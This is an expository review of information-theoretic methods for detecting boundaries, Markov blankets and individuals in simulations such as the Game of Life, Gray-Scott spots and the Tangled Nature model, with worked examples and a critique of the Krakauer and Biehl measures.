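# Numerical detection of boundaries, Markov blankets and individuals in simulated dynamical systems

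## Dynamical systems, shared information and Markov blankets

Numerical boundary detection is the attempt to compute where one thing ends and its surroundings begin, using only a record of how a system behaves. The system is usually a simulation, because every number in the record is then available and the rule that produced them is known. Researchers in artificial life, theoretical biology, neuroscience and AI safety have worked on the problem. Most of their tools come from information theory, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and from the statistics of networks of variables, where the idea of a Markov blanket originated.

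### The detection problem

A simulation produces a table of numbers. Each column is a variable, such as the state of a grid cell or the concentration of a chemical at one point, and each row is a moment in time. The columns are not labeled by object. A detection procedure uses the table to identify which variables, at which moments, make up one individual, which form its boundary, and which belong to the environment.

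John Conway's Game of Life illustrates the difficulty. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, that all update together. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. On a screen, this looks like a small object crawling across the grid, but gliders are not part of the rule, and no cell moves. After twelve steps, the three-by-three square around the glider shares no cell with the square where it began, so the glider cannot be a fixed set of cells. It is also unclear whether the dead cells around the live ones belong to the glider. They look like background, but the glider depends on them, and making one of them live will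 often destroy it.

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells update by a local rule. Doubrovinski (2026) points out in *Individuality from information and intervention* that patterns in such grids have no membranes or other built-in boundaries, and that without some further constraint the whole grid trivially counts as one individual. Two identical gliders pose a separate problem because nothing in their contents distinguishes them. Doubrovinski tells exact copies apart by altering one and checking that the other's future stays the same.

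Trying every labelling is infeasible, because the cells of a ten-by-ten grid at a single moment can be marked as inside, boundary or outside in 3^100 ways, about 5 × 10^47. A method therefore needs a way to avoid most of the search, as well as a criterion for a good boundary. Engineers usually avoid both problems by drawing the boundary themselves and then studying the inputs and outputs that cross it. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, remark that how to discover boundaries from data has received much less attention.

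### Noise, steady states and where the probabilities come from

A dynamical system is a set of variables together with a rule for how they change over time. In the Game of Life the rule is exact and time moves in steps. Most of the theory about boundaries concerns continuous variables with noise instead:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the list of all the variables, f(x) is the flow (the rate and direction of change that the present state produces), and ω is noise, rapid random kicks that stand for whatever the model leaves out. Two runs from the same starting point drift apart, so it helps to consider a cloud of many runs. In many systems the cloud changes shape for a while and then settles into a fixed distribution, called the steady state, although each run keeps moving. For a single variable with f(x) = −x, the pull towards zero balances the kicks, and the steady state is a bell curve around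 zero. A steady state need not be an equilibrium. Runs can circulate around a ring forever while the number in each part of the ring stays constant, and theorists place living things in this nonequilibrium class.

Shannon's information measures require probabilities, which a deterministic simulation does not provide. From a given starting pattern, the Game of Life has only one history, in which every cell has a definite value at every step. The investigator therefore has to supply a probability distribution.

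One way to get probabilities from a simulation is to choose a distribution over its starting states. Doubrovinski does this to relate Shannon's measures to measures based on the length of computer programs, giving equal probability to every possible pattern in one region of the grid and holding the rest of the grid fixed. A three-by-three region in the Game of Life has 512 such patterns. The alternative is to run the simulation for a long time and treat its snapshots as samples. This assumes ergodicity, meaning that one long run visits states in the same proportions as many separate runs would.

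Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, used both methods on a deterministic simulation of chemical spots that grow, divide and die. A single long run gave 500 snapshots with 96,315 observations of spots. Pearson also made three ensembles, 2,500 runs in all, in which each run began from a common configuration plus a tiny random disturbance and had at least 3,000 steps to diverge from the others. The correlation between the inside of a spot and its surroundings was −0.24 in the long run and between −0.23 and −0.25 in the ensembles. Pearson takes this agreement as only weak support for ergodicity, which seems right, since both methods start from the same settled field. The information measures also depend on the choice of distribution. A uniform distribution over patterns, for example, gives weight to states that the simulation would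 seldom reach by itself.

### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The surprisal of an outcome x is −log₂ p(x), which is large when x is improbable. Entropy is the average surprisal. A cell that is live half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A cell that is live one time in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because guessing that it is dead will usually be right. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

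Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known. If X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X that is wrong one time in ten, knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. It is symmetric in X and Y, is zero exactly when they are independent, and detects relations that correlation misses. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is its square, the correlation is zero but the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

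Conditional mutual information is what remains between X and Y once one knows a further variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / ( p(x|z) p(y|z) ) ]

Let Z be a fair bit, and let X and Y be copies of Z that are each wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors. X and Y agree 82% of the time, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits. Given Z, only the errors can vary, and because they are independent, the conditional mutual information is zero. All the dependence between X and Y came from Z, so conditioning on Z removes it. This is called screening. Most of the methods require a boundary to screen the inside from the outside, meaning that once one knows the boundary's state, the inside should provide no further information about the outside.

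Simulation data never give an exact zero, and with enough samples a statistical test will almost always reject perfect independence, so Pearson emphasizes the share of the dependence that conditioning removes. Estimates of these quantities also get sharply worse as the number of variables grows, so researchers replace the inside and the outside with a few summary numbers each (coarse-graining), such as the mean concentration in a spot's core. Summarizing X and Y cannot increase I(X;Y|Z), so any dependence that survives in the summaries also exists in the full description. However, a different or coarser choice of the boundary variable Z can leave either more or less dependence between the two sides.

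### Pearl's Markov blanket

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term Markov blanket in 1988 for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows, without loops, in which the probabilities of each variable depend directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make it independent of the rest of the network. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues give the standard way to find it, which is to take the variable's parents, its children, and its co-parents (the children's other parents).

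Five variables are enough to see why the recipe works. Let the arrows be A → X, X → C, B → C and C → D. The joint probability is then a product with one factor per variable:

p(a,b,x,c,d) = p(a) p(b) p(x|a) p(c|x,b) p(d|c)

The recipe gives {A, B, C} as the blanket of X because A is X's parent, C is its child, and B is its co-parent. The probabilities of X given the other four variables depend only on the factors that contain x, which are p(x|a) and p(c|x,b). D appears in neither, so someone who knows A, B and C learns nothing more about X from D.

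The co-parent B is the surprising member of the blanket, because X and B are independent when nothing else is known. Suppose B is a fair bit and C is 1 exactly when X and B differ. Then B alone gives no information about X, but B and C together determine it. If X is a copy of A that is wrong one time in ten, knowing A and C leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X, and also knowing B removes all of it, so {A, C} is not a blanket. A variable with two arrows into it, like C, is called a collider, and conditioning on a collider can make its independent causes dependent.

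Adding D to {A, B, C} gives another blanket, but D is redundant. Strictly, the smallest blanket is the Markov boundary, though many authors, including Beck and Ramstead, use "blanket" and "boundary" interchangeably.

Bayesian networks have no loops, so not everything about them carries over to dynamical systems, where a cell affects its medium and the medium affects the cell. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that when the diagram has loops, the set of parents, children and co-parents no longer guarantees independence. One can remove the loops by drawing a separate node for every variable at every time step. But then a blanket could be a set of nodes at one time step or a set that spans all time steps, and these two definitions impose different conditions.

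### What "blanket" can mean in a dynamical system

Pearl's term reached dynamical systems largely through the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues ask what things must do if they exist, rather than what they must do to exist. They define a thing as a set of states that a Markov blanket separates from all other states. Given a blanket, the theory says that one can describe the internal states as if they inferred the causes of what happens at the blanket; in the formulation of *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), they encode the parameters of a probability distribution over external states. The "free energy" is an upper bound on the surprisal of the thing's own states. Friston and colleagues accept that the principle, as a piece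 of mathematics, is not falsifiable, but one can determine whether a particular simulated cell has a blanket, and much of the numerical work tries to do this. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a statistician's model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world, and argue that the literature conflates the two. They find the shift in meaning in papers by Friston and co-workers from 2012 onwards, and their main example is his 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" of particles.

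The theory divides all the variables into external states η, internal states μ, and a blanket made up of sensory states s and active states a. In a single cell, the sensory states might be those of the surface membrane, and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it. Researchers have used the word "blanket" for three properties of such a partition.

Sparse coupling is a property of the equations of motion:

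dη/dt = f(η, s, a) + noise
ds/dt = f(η, s, a) + noise
da/dt = f(s, a, μ) + noise
dμ/dt = f(s, a, μ) + noise

Each line has its own function f and its own independent noise. Internal states do not appear in the first two lines, and external states do not appear in the last two, so internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket. One can check this from the equations alone, without computing probabilities. The Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the flow) must have zeros in the entries that link internal and external states.

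A steady-state blanket is a property of the long-run distribution at a single instant:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b), with b = (s, a)

A Markov blanket, as described in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), requires that the internal state μ give no additional information about the external state η once the blanket state b is known. When the distribution is Gaussian, this means that the block of the inverse covariance matrix linking μ and η is zero. In other cases, one can estimate the conditional mutual information I(μ;η|b) from snapshots and check how close it is to zero.

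A path blanket applies the same condition to whole trajectories, so the internal and external trajectories are independent given the blanket's trajectory. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) requires this of any object of study for as long as one observes it. The condition follows from the four equations above. At each small step, the new external and sensory values depend only on η, s and a, while the new active and internal values depend only on s, a and μ. The probability of an entire trajectory, from a given starting state, is therefore a product of one factor without μ and another without η. Once the blanket's trajectory is fixed, the product splits into a function of the external trajectory and a function of the internal one, so the two are independent. Beck and Ramstead describe the recorded blanket as a known driving force that acts on two separate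 systems.

That argument relies on the split into sensory and active states. Beck and Ramstead state the result for looser equations, in which the boundary as a whole may depend on both sides. But a single boundary variable that takes direct input from both inside and outside is a collider, like C in the five-variable network, and conditioning on its history can make the two sides dependent. The result therefore requires each boundary variable to take direct input from one side only.

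These three properties are not equivalent. Aguilera and colleagues stress that neither sparse coupling nor a steady-state blanket entails the other. In reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) derives the extra conditions under which sparse coupling does produce a steady-state blanket. Part of the dispute is verbal, because Friston and colleagues define sparse coupling more narrowly than the absence of direct influence, and their definition includes the terms needed for independence. There is less dispute about paths. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely reason to expect the inside and the outside to be independent given the blanket's present state, but that under mild assumptions they are independent given its history.

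The single-instant condition can fail when a system has memory. If a pulse of some chemical passed a cell an hour ago, the cell and the water nearby may both still hold a trace of it, while the receptors on the membrane have long since reset. Inside and outside then share information that the present blanket has lost. *Causal blankets* (2020) objects that the condition therefore rules out something as ordinary as an old memory that an agent is not currently acting on. The recorded history of the receptors would include the pulse, so a condition that uses this history is easier to justify. It is also much harder to test, because a history of a thousand steps has a thousand numbers for every variable, and information estimates deteriorate quickly at that size.

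## Scoring a set of variables by how well it predicts its own future

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) starts from the inside alone, whereas the blanket conditions concern what lies between an inside and an outside. It defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future, so knowing its present state reduces uncertainty about its next one. The same five authors published a revised version in a journal under the same title in 2020.

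Krakauer and colleagues left membranes and replication out of the definition because some biological cases don't fit those criteria neatly. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, and the colony does not replicate either, yet it persists and adapts. A virus can copy itself only with the machinery of its host. A human body contains roughly as many microbes as human cells. They therefore allow individuality to come in degrees and occur at any level of organisation, and individuals can be nested, as organelles are within cells. Ideally, visitors to another planet could find its individuals from a table of measurements, knowing almost nothing about what life there looks like.

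### From measurements to a score

The investigator starts with repeated measurements of quantities such as chemical concentrations, the abundance of cell types or the firing rates of neurons. The investigator groups these into coarser variables, assigns some of them to a candidate system S, and treats the rest as its environment E. A score measures how well the present predicts S′, the state of the system one step later. The investigator moves variables between S and E and recalculates the score until adding more variables to S no longer improves the prediction.

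The total predictability of the next state is I(S′;S,E), the reduction in uncertainty about S′ from knowing both S and E. Adding and subtracting H(S′|S) divides it into two parts:

I(S′;S,E) = H(S′) − H(S′|S,E)
= [H(S′) − H(S′|S)] + [H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,E)]
= I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

This is the chain rule for mutual information. Starting from E instead gives the same total, divided differently:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

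The two divisions disagree about any information that S and E both hold about S′. If one starts from S, this overlap counts towards the system, and if one starts from E, it counts towards the environment. Nothing in the arithmetic favours either choice. Krakauer and colleagues keep three of the four terms and attach a form of individuality to each:

- Organismal individuality: A* = I(S′;S)
- Colonial individuality: A = I(S′;S|E)
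- Environmentally determined individuality: nC = I(S′;E|S)

The term nC stands for "not closed". When nC is zero, the system is informationally closed, meaning that the environment adds no information about the system's next state beyond what its current state provides. A high nC means that explaining the candidate requires looking outside it. Krakauer and colleagues give vortices sustained by a temperature gradient in a fluid as an example of the structures this term would detect.

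If every cell in the Game of Life is live or dead with equal probability, independently of the others, a cell's next state has an entropy of 0.85 bits. The current states of the cell and its eight neighbours determine it completely. The cell's own state alone supplies only 0.01 bits of information about the next state (A*). Once the neighbours are known, the cell's state supplies 0.11 bits (A), because it matters only when exactly two neighbours are live. Once the cell's state is known, the neighbours supply 0.84 bits (nC). By any of these measures, one cell in a random grid is a poor individual.

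A* can never exceed the entropy of S, so a variable that never changes scores zero however durable it is. A block of permanently live cells scores above zero only if the chosen probability distribution includes histories in which it is absent. The score also depends on the length of the time step. A bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step shares 0.53 bits of information with its value one step later, but only 0.008 bits with its value ten steps later. Krakauer and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know the right time scale in advance, and hope to find it along with the boundary when searching for individuals.

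### Unique, shared and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates the overlap from the rest. It divides I(S′;S,E) into four non-negative parts. Some information about S′ is unique to S, some is unique to E, some is shared (available from either), and some is synergistic, available only to someone who knows both. The earlier terms are sums of these parts:

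- A* = shared + unique to S
- A = synergistic + unique to S
- nC = synergistic + unique to E
- I(S′;E) = shared + unique to E

Ordinary mutual information gives only three independent equations for the four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition, usually of what counts as shared. Theorists have proposed several and have not agreed on one. A*, A and nC are ordinary information quantities that can be computed without the decomposition, so the choice of definition affects only how much of each score counts as shared or synergistic.

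Subtracting A from A* cancels the unique information and leaves shared minus synergistic information. In the 2020 paper, Krakauer and colleagues interpret this difference as the balance between what a system encodes innately about its environment and what it must obtain through continuing interaction. In their earlier preprint, they wrote that the difference should be high when individual and environment interact synergistically, which contradicts the formula, because synergy lowers the difference. In the 2020 paper they use A for colonies, which fits their description of microbes that share little information with their surroundings and regulate themselves by interacting with them.

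### Three one-bit systems

Three tiny systems show how far the scores can diverge. S and E are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they are independent except where noted in the table. In the XOR system, the next state is 1 exactly when S and E differ. In the mirrored system, S keeps its value and E always equals S. In the driven system, S takes E's previous value. The table also includes a plain memory, which keeps its value beside an unrelated environment. All figures are in bits.

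| System | A* = I(S′;S) | A = I(S′;S\|E) | nC = I(S′;E\|S) | I(S′;E) | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain memory: S′ = S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | unique to S |
| XOR: S′ = S xor E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | synergistic |
| Mirrored: S′ = S, E = S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | shared |
| Driven: S′ = E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | unique to E |

In every row, S and E together perfectly predict S′, so the total is always 1 bit. Because the four parts cannot be negative, the zeros in each row also determine the decomposition under any definition of shared information.

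For the XOR system, A* is zero and A gives S the maximum score. Neither measure is satisfactory on its own, because S alone doesn't help predict S′ but determines it once E is known. The same holds for E, which is why nC is also 1 bit. The 1 bit of information about S′ can't be correctly divided between system and environment, because predicting S′ requires knowing both.

The mirrored system reverses the two scores. A is zero because E provides all the information that S could add about its own future, even though S preserves its state perfectly. Relying on A would therefore exclude any organism whose surroundings contain a complete record of it. A* has the opposite fault. If the rule were S′ = E, and E never changed and began with the same value as S, the table of numbers would be identical and A* would still be 1 bit, although S would be copying its environment.

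In the driven system, A* and A are both zero, as they should be, and only nC equals one bit. However, nC has the same value in the XOR system, where the next state depends on both the environment and the system's current state. No single score therefore distinguishes all four rows, but A* and A together do. A high A* with a low A indicates information that the environment duplicates, and the reverse indicates synergy.

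### The autonomy measure of 2008

Three of the five authors, Bertschinger, Olbrich and Ay, had worked through this ambiguity with Jürgen Jost in *Autonomy* (2008). Their first proposal was the information between a system's consecutive states, given the history of the environment:

A_m = I(S′;S | the last m states of E)

Krakauer and colleagues' colonial score conditions on only the latest state of the environment E. Conditioning on a longer history can change how much predictive information is attributed to the system S. Suppose S stores a value it received from E five steps ago. The score counts that memory if it conditions on only the latest state of E, but not if it conditions on the last five.

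Bertschinger and colleagues found the conditional measure appropriate when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act synergistically. When the system has full control over its environment, they recommend the plain I(S′;S), because the conditional measure would assign no autonomy to a system that leaves a faithful trace of itself in its surroundings, as in the mirrored row. When influence runs both ways, we cannot tell from the record whether the system or the environment produced the correlation.

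Their remedy, when the investigator knows how the parts interact, is a causal version that uses interventions. As Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, the investigator sets the system's present state, drawing it from the distribution that the system normally shows, and measures the effect on the next state. In the mirrored system, this distinguishes the two possible rules. If one sets S at random and leaves E alone, S′ depends on S under the rule S′ = S but not under the rule S′ = E. Intervention does not help with XOR, because changing either bit changes the result.

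All of this takes the boundary as given, a distinction that *Autonomy* calls "seemingly innocent". Albantakis also lists finding the agent's borders as an open problem. She studied Markov Brains, small networks that she evolved in simulation to navigate a space. The designer had already labelled their units as sensors, hidden units and motors, so she did not have to look for a boundary. She used the sensors' states in place of the environment's, since the environment sets the sensors directly. For a deterministic network, the conditional measure then reduces to the uncertainty about the hidden and motor units given the sensor history. She cautions that such values depend on the task in which one observes the agent, and so are not properties of the agent itself.

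### Moving the boundary

To locate a boundary, a score must stop rising in the right place, and neither A* nor A does. Krakauer and colleagues (2020) prove that moving a variable from the environment into the system never lowers either score, so the best individual is always the whole table. For example, one plain memory has an A* of 1 bit, and a pair of unrelated memories has an A* of 2 bits. They acknowledge that the scores cannot locate precise boundaries without a penalty on size, but they do not choose one. Dividing by the number of variables would be an obvious penalty, but it gives the single memory and the unrelated pair the same score of 1 bit per variable.

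The non-closure term behaves differently. If D is the variable that moves into the system and R is the environment that remains, then

new nC = old nC − I(S′;D|S) + I(D′;R|D,S,S′)

The subtracted term is the influence from D, which is now internal. The added term is the influence on D from the remaining environment, which now acts on the enlarged system. Krakauer and colleagues suggest accepting a variable if adding it raises autonomy and lowers nC. This works for an XOR system whose environment is a single bit that keeps its value. Adding that bit to the system raises A* from 0 to 2 bits and lowers nC from 1 bit to 0. The rule also rejects an unrelated memory, because adding it does not change nC.

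On a grid, a search that requires nC to fall at every step would never grow beyond its starting cell. Adding a neighbour to a random Game of Life cell makes one of the eight influences on that cell internal, but it also brings in influences from the neighbour's own surroundings, so nC nearly doubles.

Synergy can also make the search stop too early. For example, suppose that at each step two of three bits become fresh coin flips, and the third takes whatever value preserves the parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even). No single bit or pair predicts its own future, but the three together carry one bit of information forward indefinitely. If the search starts from a single bit and adds a second, A* stays at zero, and a rule that stops when prediction no longer improves will stop there. Trying every set would avoid this, but it is as infeasible as trying every labelling of a grid.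 *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment.

The preprint contains one check that does not require any measurement of the environment. Krakauer and colleagues call a system sufficient when its earlier states add nothing to what its present state reveals about the next one. If system and environment together have no memory beyond their present state, then

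I(S′;E|S) = I(S′;S₋₁|S) + I(S′;E|S₋₁,S)

where S₋₁ is the system's previous state. Neither term on the right can be negative, so a closed system is always sufficient. It follows that if a candidate's past helps to predict its future, over and above its present, its boundary is open somewhere. The converse fails. A system that copies a fresh coin flip from outside at every step is sufficient, since its past predicts nothing, but the environment determines it entirely.

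### Summary variables that predict themselves

The parity of the three bits is a perfectly good self-predicting variable, but it is not one of the measured variables or any subset of them. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth search for variables of this kind in *Dynamical independence* (2023). Instead of sorting columns into system and environment, they look for a summary X = f(Z) of the full detailed state Z whose future one can predict as well from X as from X and Z together. In the notation above, the condition is

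I(X′;Z|X) = 0

If f selects some of the variables, so that X = S, this is the condition nC = 0. Dynamical independence therefore extends informational closure from subsets of variables to functions of them. The parity is dynamically independent, since knowing the individual bits does not improve a prediction of the next parity from the current one.

A closely related idea appears in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), under the name causal independence. Granger causality measures how much the past of one time series improves the prediction of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. The paper suggests computing this quantity from the microscopic variables to a candidate summary and choosing the summary that minimises it. It also notes that several summary variables may together be nearly independent of the microscopic variables even when each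 one alone is less so. The XOR system with its persistent environment is an example, because predicting S alone requires information from outside S, while predicting the pair requires no information from outside the pair.

Pure noise can satisfy closure, as *Software in the natural world* (2024) points out in extending Barnett and Seth's framework. In the three-bit system, each bit alone passes because its next value is a fresh coin flip, which knowing the full state does not help to predict. Also requiring a high I(X′;X) excludes such cases, since it is 1 bit for the parity and zero for any single bit. I(X′;X) is Krakauer and colleagues' organismal score, applied here to a summary.

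The two methods also return different kinds of answer. One returns a set of columns, which has an outside made up of the other columns. Dynamical independence returns a summary, such as the average temperature of a room, which may depend on every variable in the table and so have no outside. It identifies a level of description at which a system runs by itself, and that level belongs to a localized object only in some cases.

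### What simulations have computed

The 2014 preprint sets out its procedure without running it on any system. The 2020 paper does include a computation, on two coupled units with values +1 and −1, one of which is the system and the other the environment. The probability of the system's next value s′ is

p(s′|s,e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2s′(δ + αs + βe + γse)])

Here α is the strength of the system's memory, β is the influence of the environment, γ is the influence of the two in combination, and δ is a constant bias. When γ is zero and the environment is random at each step, A* and A are indistinguishable, and both measure information unique to the system. As γ grows, A* and A diverge. Organismal individuality remains only where α is high, and colonial individuality is clearest where α and β are both low. This is expected from the one-bit systems, because when α = β = 0 and γ is large, the rule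 becomes XOR apart from a relabelling of the values.

In the more revealing run, the environment has its own memory, and strong coupling to it produces a high A* with low A and nC. Krakauer and colleagues describe this as adaptation, in which the system has internalised what used to flow in from outside. But their formula gives the same result for a system that only copies its environment. At their setting, where the environment keeps its value 98% of the time, a system with no memory (α = 0) and very strong coupling always takes the environment's last value. It scores 0.87 bits on A*, zero on A and 0.13 bits on nC. By A*, a thermometer in a slowly changing room would be an organismal individual. The zero on A is a sign that the system only copies, though A would also be zero for an organism that its surroundings mirror perfectly.

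These calculations fix the boundary in advance, with one unit on each side. Krakauer and colleagues leave an optimal algorithm for finding the boundary to future work. Bertschinger and colleagues had also specified the boundary in advance when they earlier evaluated their autonomy measure on simple automata, a moving agent, gliders in the Game of Life and an automaton that Francisco Varela and co-workers built in 1974. That automaton models autopoiesis, the process by which a living system keeps producing its own parts.

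*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) is the largest application. It asked whether species or groups of species better predict their own futures in the Tangled Nature model, a simulation of evolving ecosystems. Each species is a string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 possible species. A quarter of the possible interactions between species are active, with random strengths that may help or harm. The more an organism benefits from the species around it, the more likely it is to reproduce, and mutations turn its offspring into members of other species. The ecosystem spends long periods with a stable set of species, broken by episodes of reorganisation.

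Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each mutation rate. Because the populations keep evolving, their distribution changes over time, so the researchers estimated probabilities across runs at each generation. For groups of 1 to 15 species, they computed A* between the group's populations in successive generations and divided it by the number of species. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did, and groups of five or six scored highest. At a mutation rate of 0.04, groups of three scored highest. At 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations remained.

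A rise in the score per species with group size is more informative than a rise in the raw score, because the raw score can only rise as a given group expands. The average rises only if the group's joint record predicts more than its members' separate records would lead one to expect. In a control run that supports this reading, Rajpal and colleagues gave all interactions the same weight, and the advantage of groups disappeared beyond pairs. In the original model, the high-scoring groups of six had markedly asymmetric interactions, with a prominent predator–prey relation.

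The result depends on two simplifications. Rajpal and colleagues estimated mutual information with Gaussian formulas, which use only covariances and would miss a dependence like XOR. They also reduced the environment to a single number, the total population of all other species. This does not affect A*, but any error it causes in nC is an underestimate, and they report nC as much weaker than A*. They interpret the groups as units of selection, although they measured joint predictability. They also ranked sampled groups by size instead of growing a boundary around a particular group.

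In all these calculations, S and S′ are the same variables at successive moments. This works for a species, whose population stays in one column of the table, but not for a glider, which soon occupies none of the cells it started in. The scores also provide no way to tell one exact copy from another.

Predicting one's own future is also a weaker property than heredity. In *Which Structures Carry Information?*, van der Wijngaart searches records of self-copying computer programs for structures that replicate, vary, direct the production of other structures and then replicate again. He tests the causal links by replaying the simulation with changes. His search found a candidate family in all 39 previously unseen runs that had births, though his preregistered test failed in two of them because of how he had defined the reference family. The plain memory would score a full bit on A* but fail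 his criterion, because nothing copies it.

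## Finding individuals as patterns in cellular automata

A glider soon leaves the cells it started in, so no fixed set of variables can describe it for long. *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2016) describes the same problem with a bacterium. In a model made of particles, the particles that make up the bacterium today will later include some it has excreted and exclude those it has since absorbed. In a model made of points in space, such as a grid, the bacterium swims away from the chosen points.

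Relabelling the cells at every step would solve both problems, and Biehl and colleagues think that the search procedure of Krakauer and colleagues can do this. They also describe a further problem, which they call counterfactual variation. If the same glider starts one cell lower, it occupies different cells at every later step. Mutual information averages over all possible runs, so any division into system and environment based on it is the same in every run, wherever the glider is. Beck and Ramstead fit changing labels to a particular recording of moving particles. Biehl and colleagues look for individuals among patterns instead of sets of variables.

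A pattern, in their sense, is a choice of cells, at any places and times, with a value for each. For example, a glider from its formation to its collision with something else is one pattern, which occurs in some runs of the grid and not in others. A random scatter of cells with values is also a pattern, so they need a criterion to pick out the interesting ones.

### Integration

Their criterion is that every part of an individual should make the rest of it more probable. Half a soap bubble hardly ever exists without the other half. An arm makes it very likely that there is a human body attached, and hardly affects the chance of finding a rock nearby. In *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (2017), Biehl, Ikegami and Polani turn this into a number. They cut a pattern x into parts x₁, …, xₙ and calculate

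log₂ [ p(x) / ( p(x₁) p(x₂) … p(xₙ) ) ]

p(x) is the probability that the whole pattern occurs in a run, and p(x₁) is the probability that the first part occurs, with or without the rest. In a deterministic grid where all starting states are equally likely, these are the fractions of starting states that lead to the pattern and to the part. The result is positive when the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

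The complete local integration of the pattern, written ι(x), is its smallest local integration over all ways of cutting it into two or more parts. A pattern with ι(x) above zero counts as an individual. The minimum is needed because a pattern made of two unrelated things looks well integrated on most cuts, and only the cut between them shows that they are unrelated.

The simpler of the two test systems is small enough to work through by hand. It has two bits, which start independently as 0 or 1 with equal probability and keep their values for three moments. A run fills a grid of six cells, with a row for each bit and a column for each moment. Four runs are possible, each with probability 1/4. The table gives the values for two patterns in the run where the top bit is 0 and the bottom bit is 1.

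| Pattern | Cut | p(whole) / product of parts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, all three moments | one moment from the other two | (1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 2 | 1 |
| Top row, all three moments | three single cells | (1/2) / (1/8) = 4 | 2 |
| Both rows, all six cells | six single cells | (1/4) / (1/64) = 16 | 4 |
| Both rows, all six cells | top row from bottom row | (1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 1 | 0 |

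Apart from the choice of moment, the two cuts listed are the only ways to divide the top row, so its integration is 1 bit and it is an individual. Separating all six cells gives 4 bits, but cutting only between the rows gives the minimum of zero, as it should, because the rows are independent.

### What the small systems showed

In each of the four runs, Biehl and colleagues found eight integrated patterns with more than one cell, four in each row, and all of them scored exactly 1 bit. The four are the row at all three moments and the row at any two moments, including the first and third without the second. No pattern spanned both rows, but the measure did not rank a row's whole history above parts of it. Biehl and colleagues speculate that individuals within individuals might one day correspond to something like cells within an organism. In this system, they look more like a result of the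 measure not singling out one pattern per row.

The second test system adds noise. At each step the pair of bits stays as it is with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the other three combinations with probability 0.01, so all 64 conceivable runs can now happen. In a run without jumps, the eight earlier patterns still score more than ten times higher than any others, but weak new patterns appear that extend across both rows. Each row by itself keeps its value over one step with probability 0.98, so two independent rows would both keep their values with probability 0.9604. The actual probability is 0.97, because some jumps change both rows at once. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.01, which gives the two rows over two moments an integration of about 0.014 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for a single row. Because any integration above zero meets the criterion, this weak dependence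 makes the two rows one individual. A cut-off above zero would exclude it, but Biehl and colleagues do not propose one.

Some of the new patterns also pass from one row to the other, as a glider must. In 2016 Biehl and colleagues had looked for such behaviour in the Game of Life, on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges join, with all 65,536 starting states equally likely. They scored patterns only by the cut into single cells, which gives 4 bits to a pair of unrelated bits. A high score is therefore necessary for integration but far from sufficient. For one run with a moving pattern, they tried every choice of 14 of the 16 cells at each of three successive steps, about 1.7 million patterns. The scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4, and the cells in the best pattern changed from step to step. When they moved the starting state down by one cell, the cells that had been best scored 39.8, and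 the same choice moved down by one cell scored 54.4 again.

That last figure was guaranteed, because a shift leaves every probability unchanged on a grid with joined edges. The drop to 39.8 does show that the best cells depend on the run. But leaving out two cells in sixteen is far from finding a glider, and Biehl and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive about structures that matter for agents.

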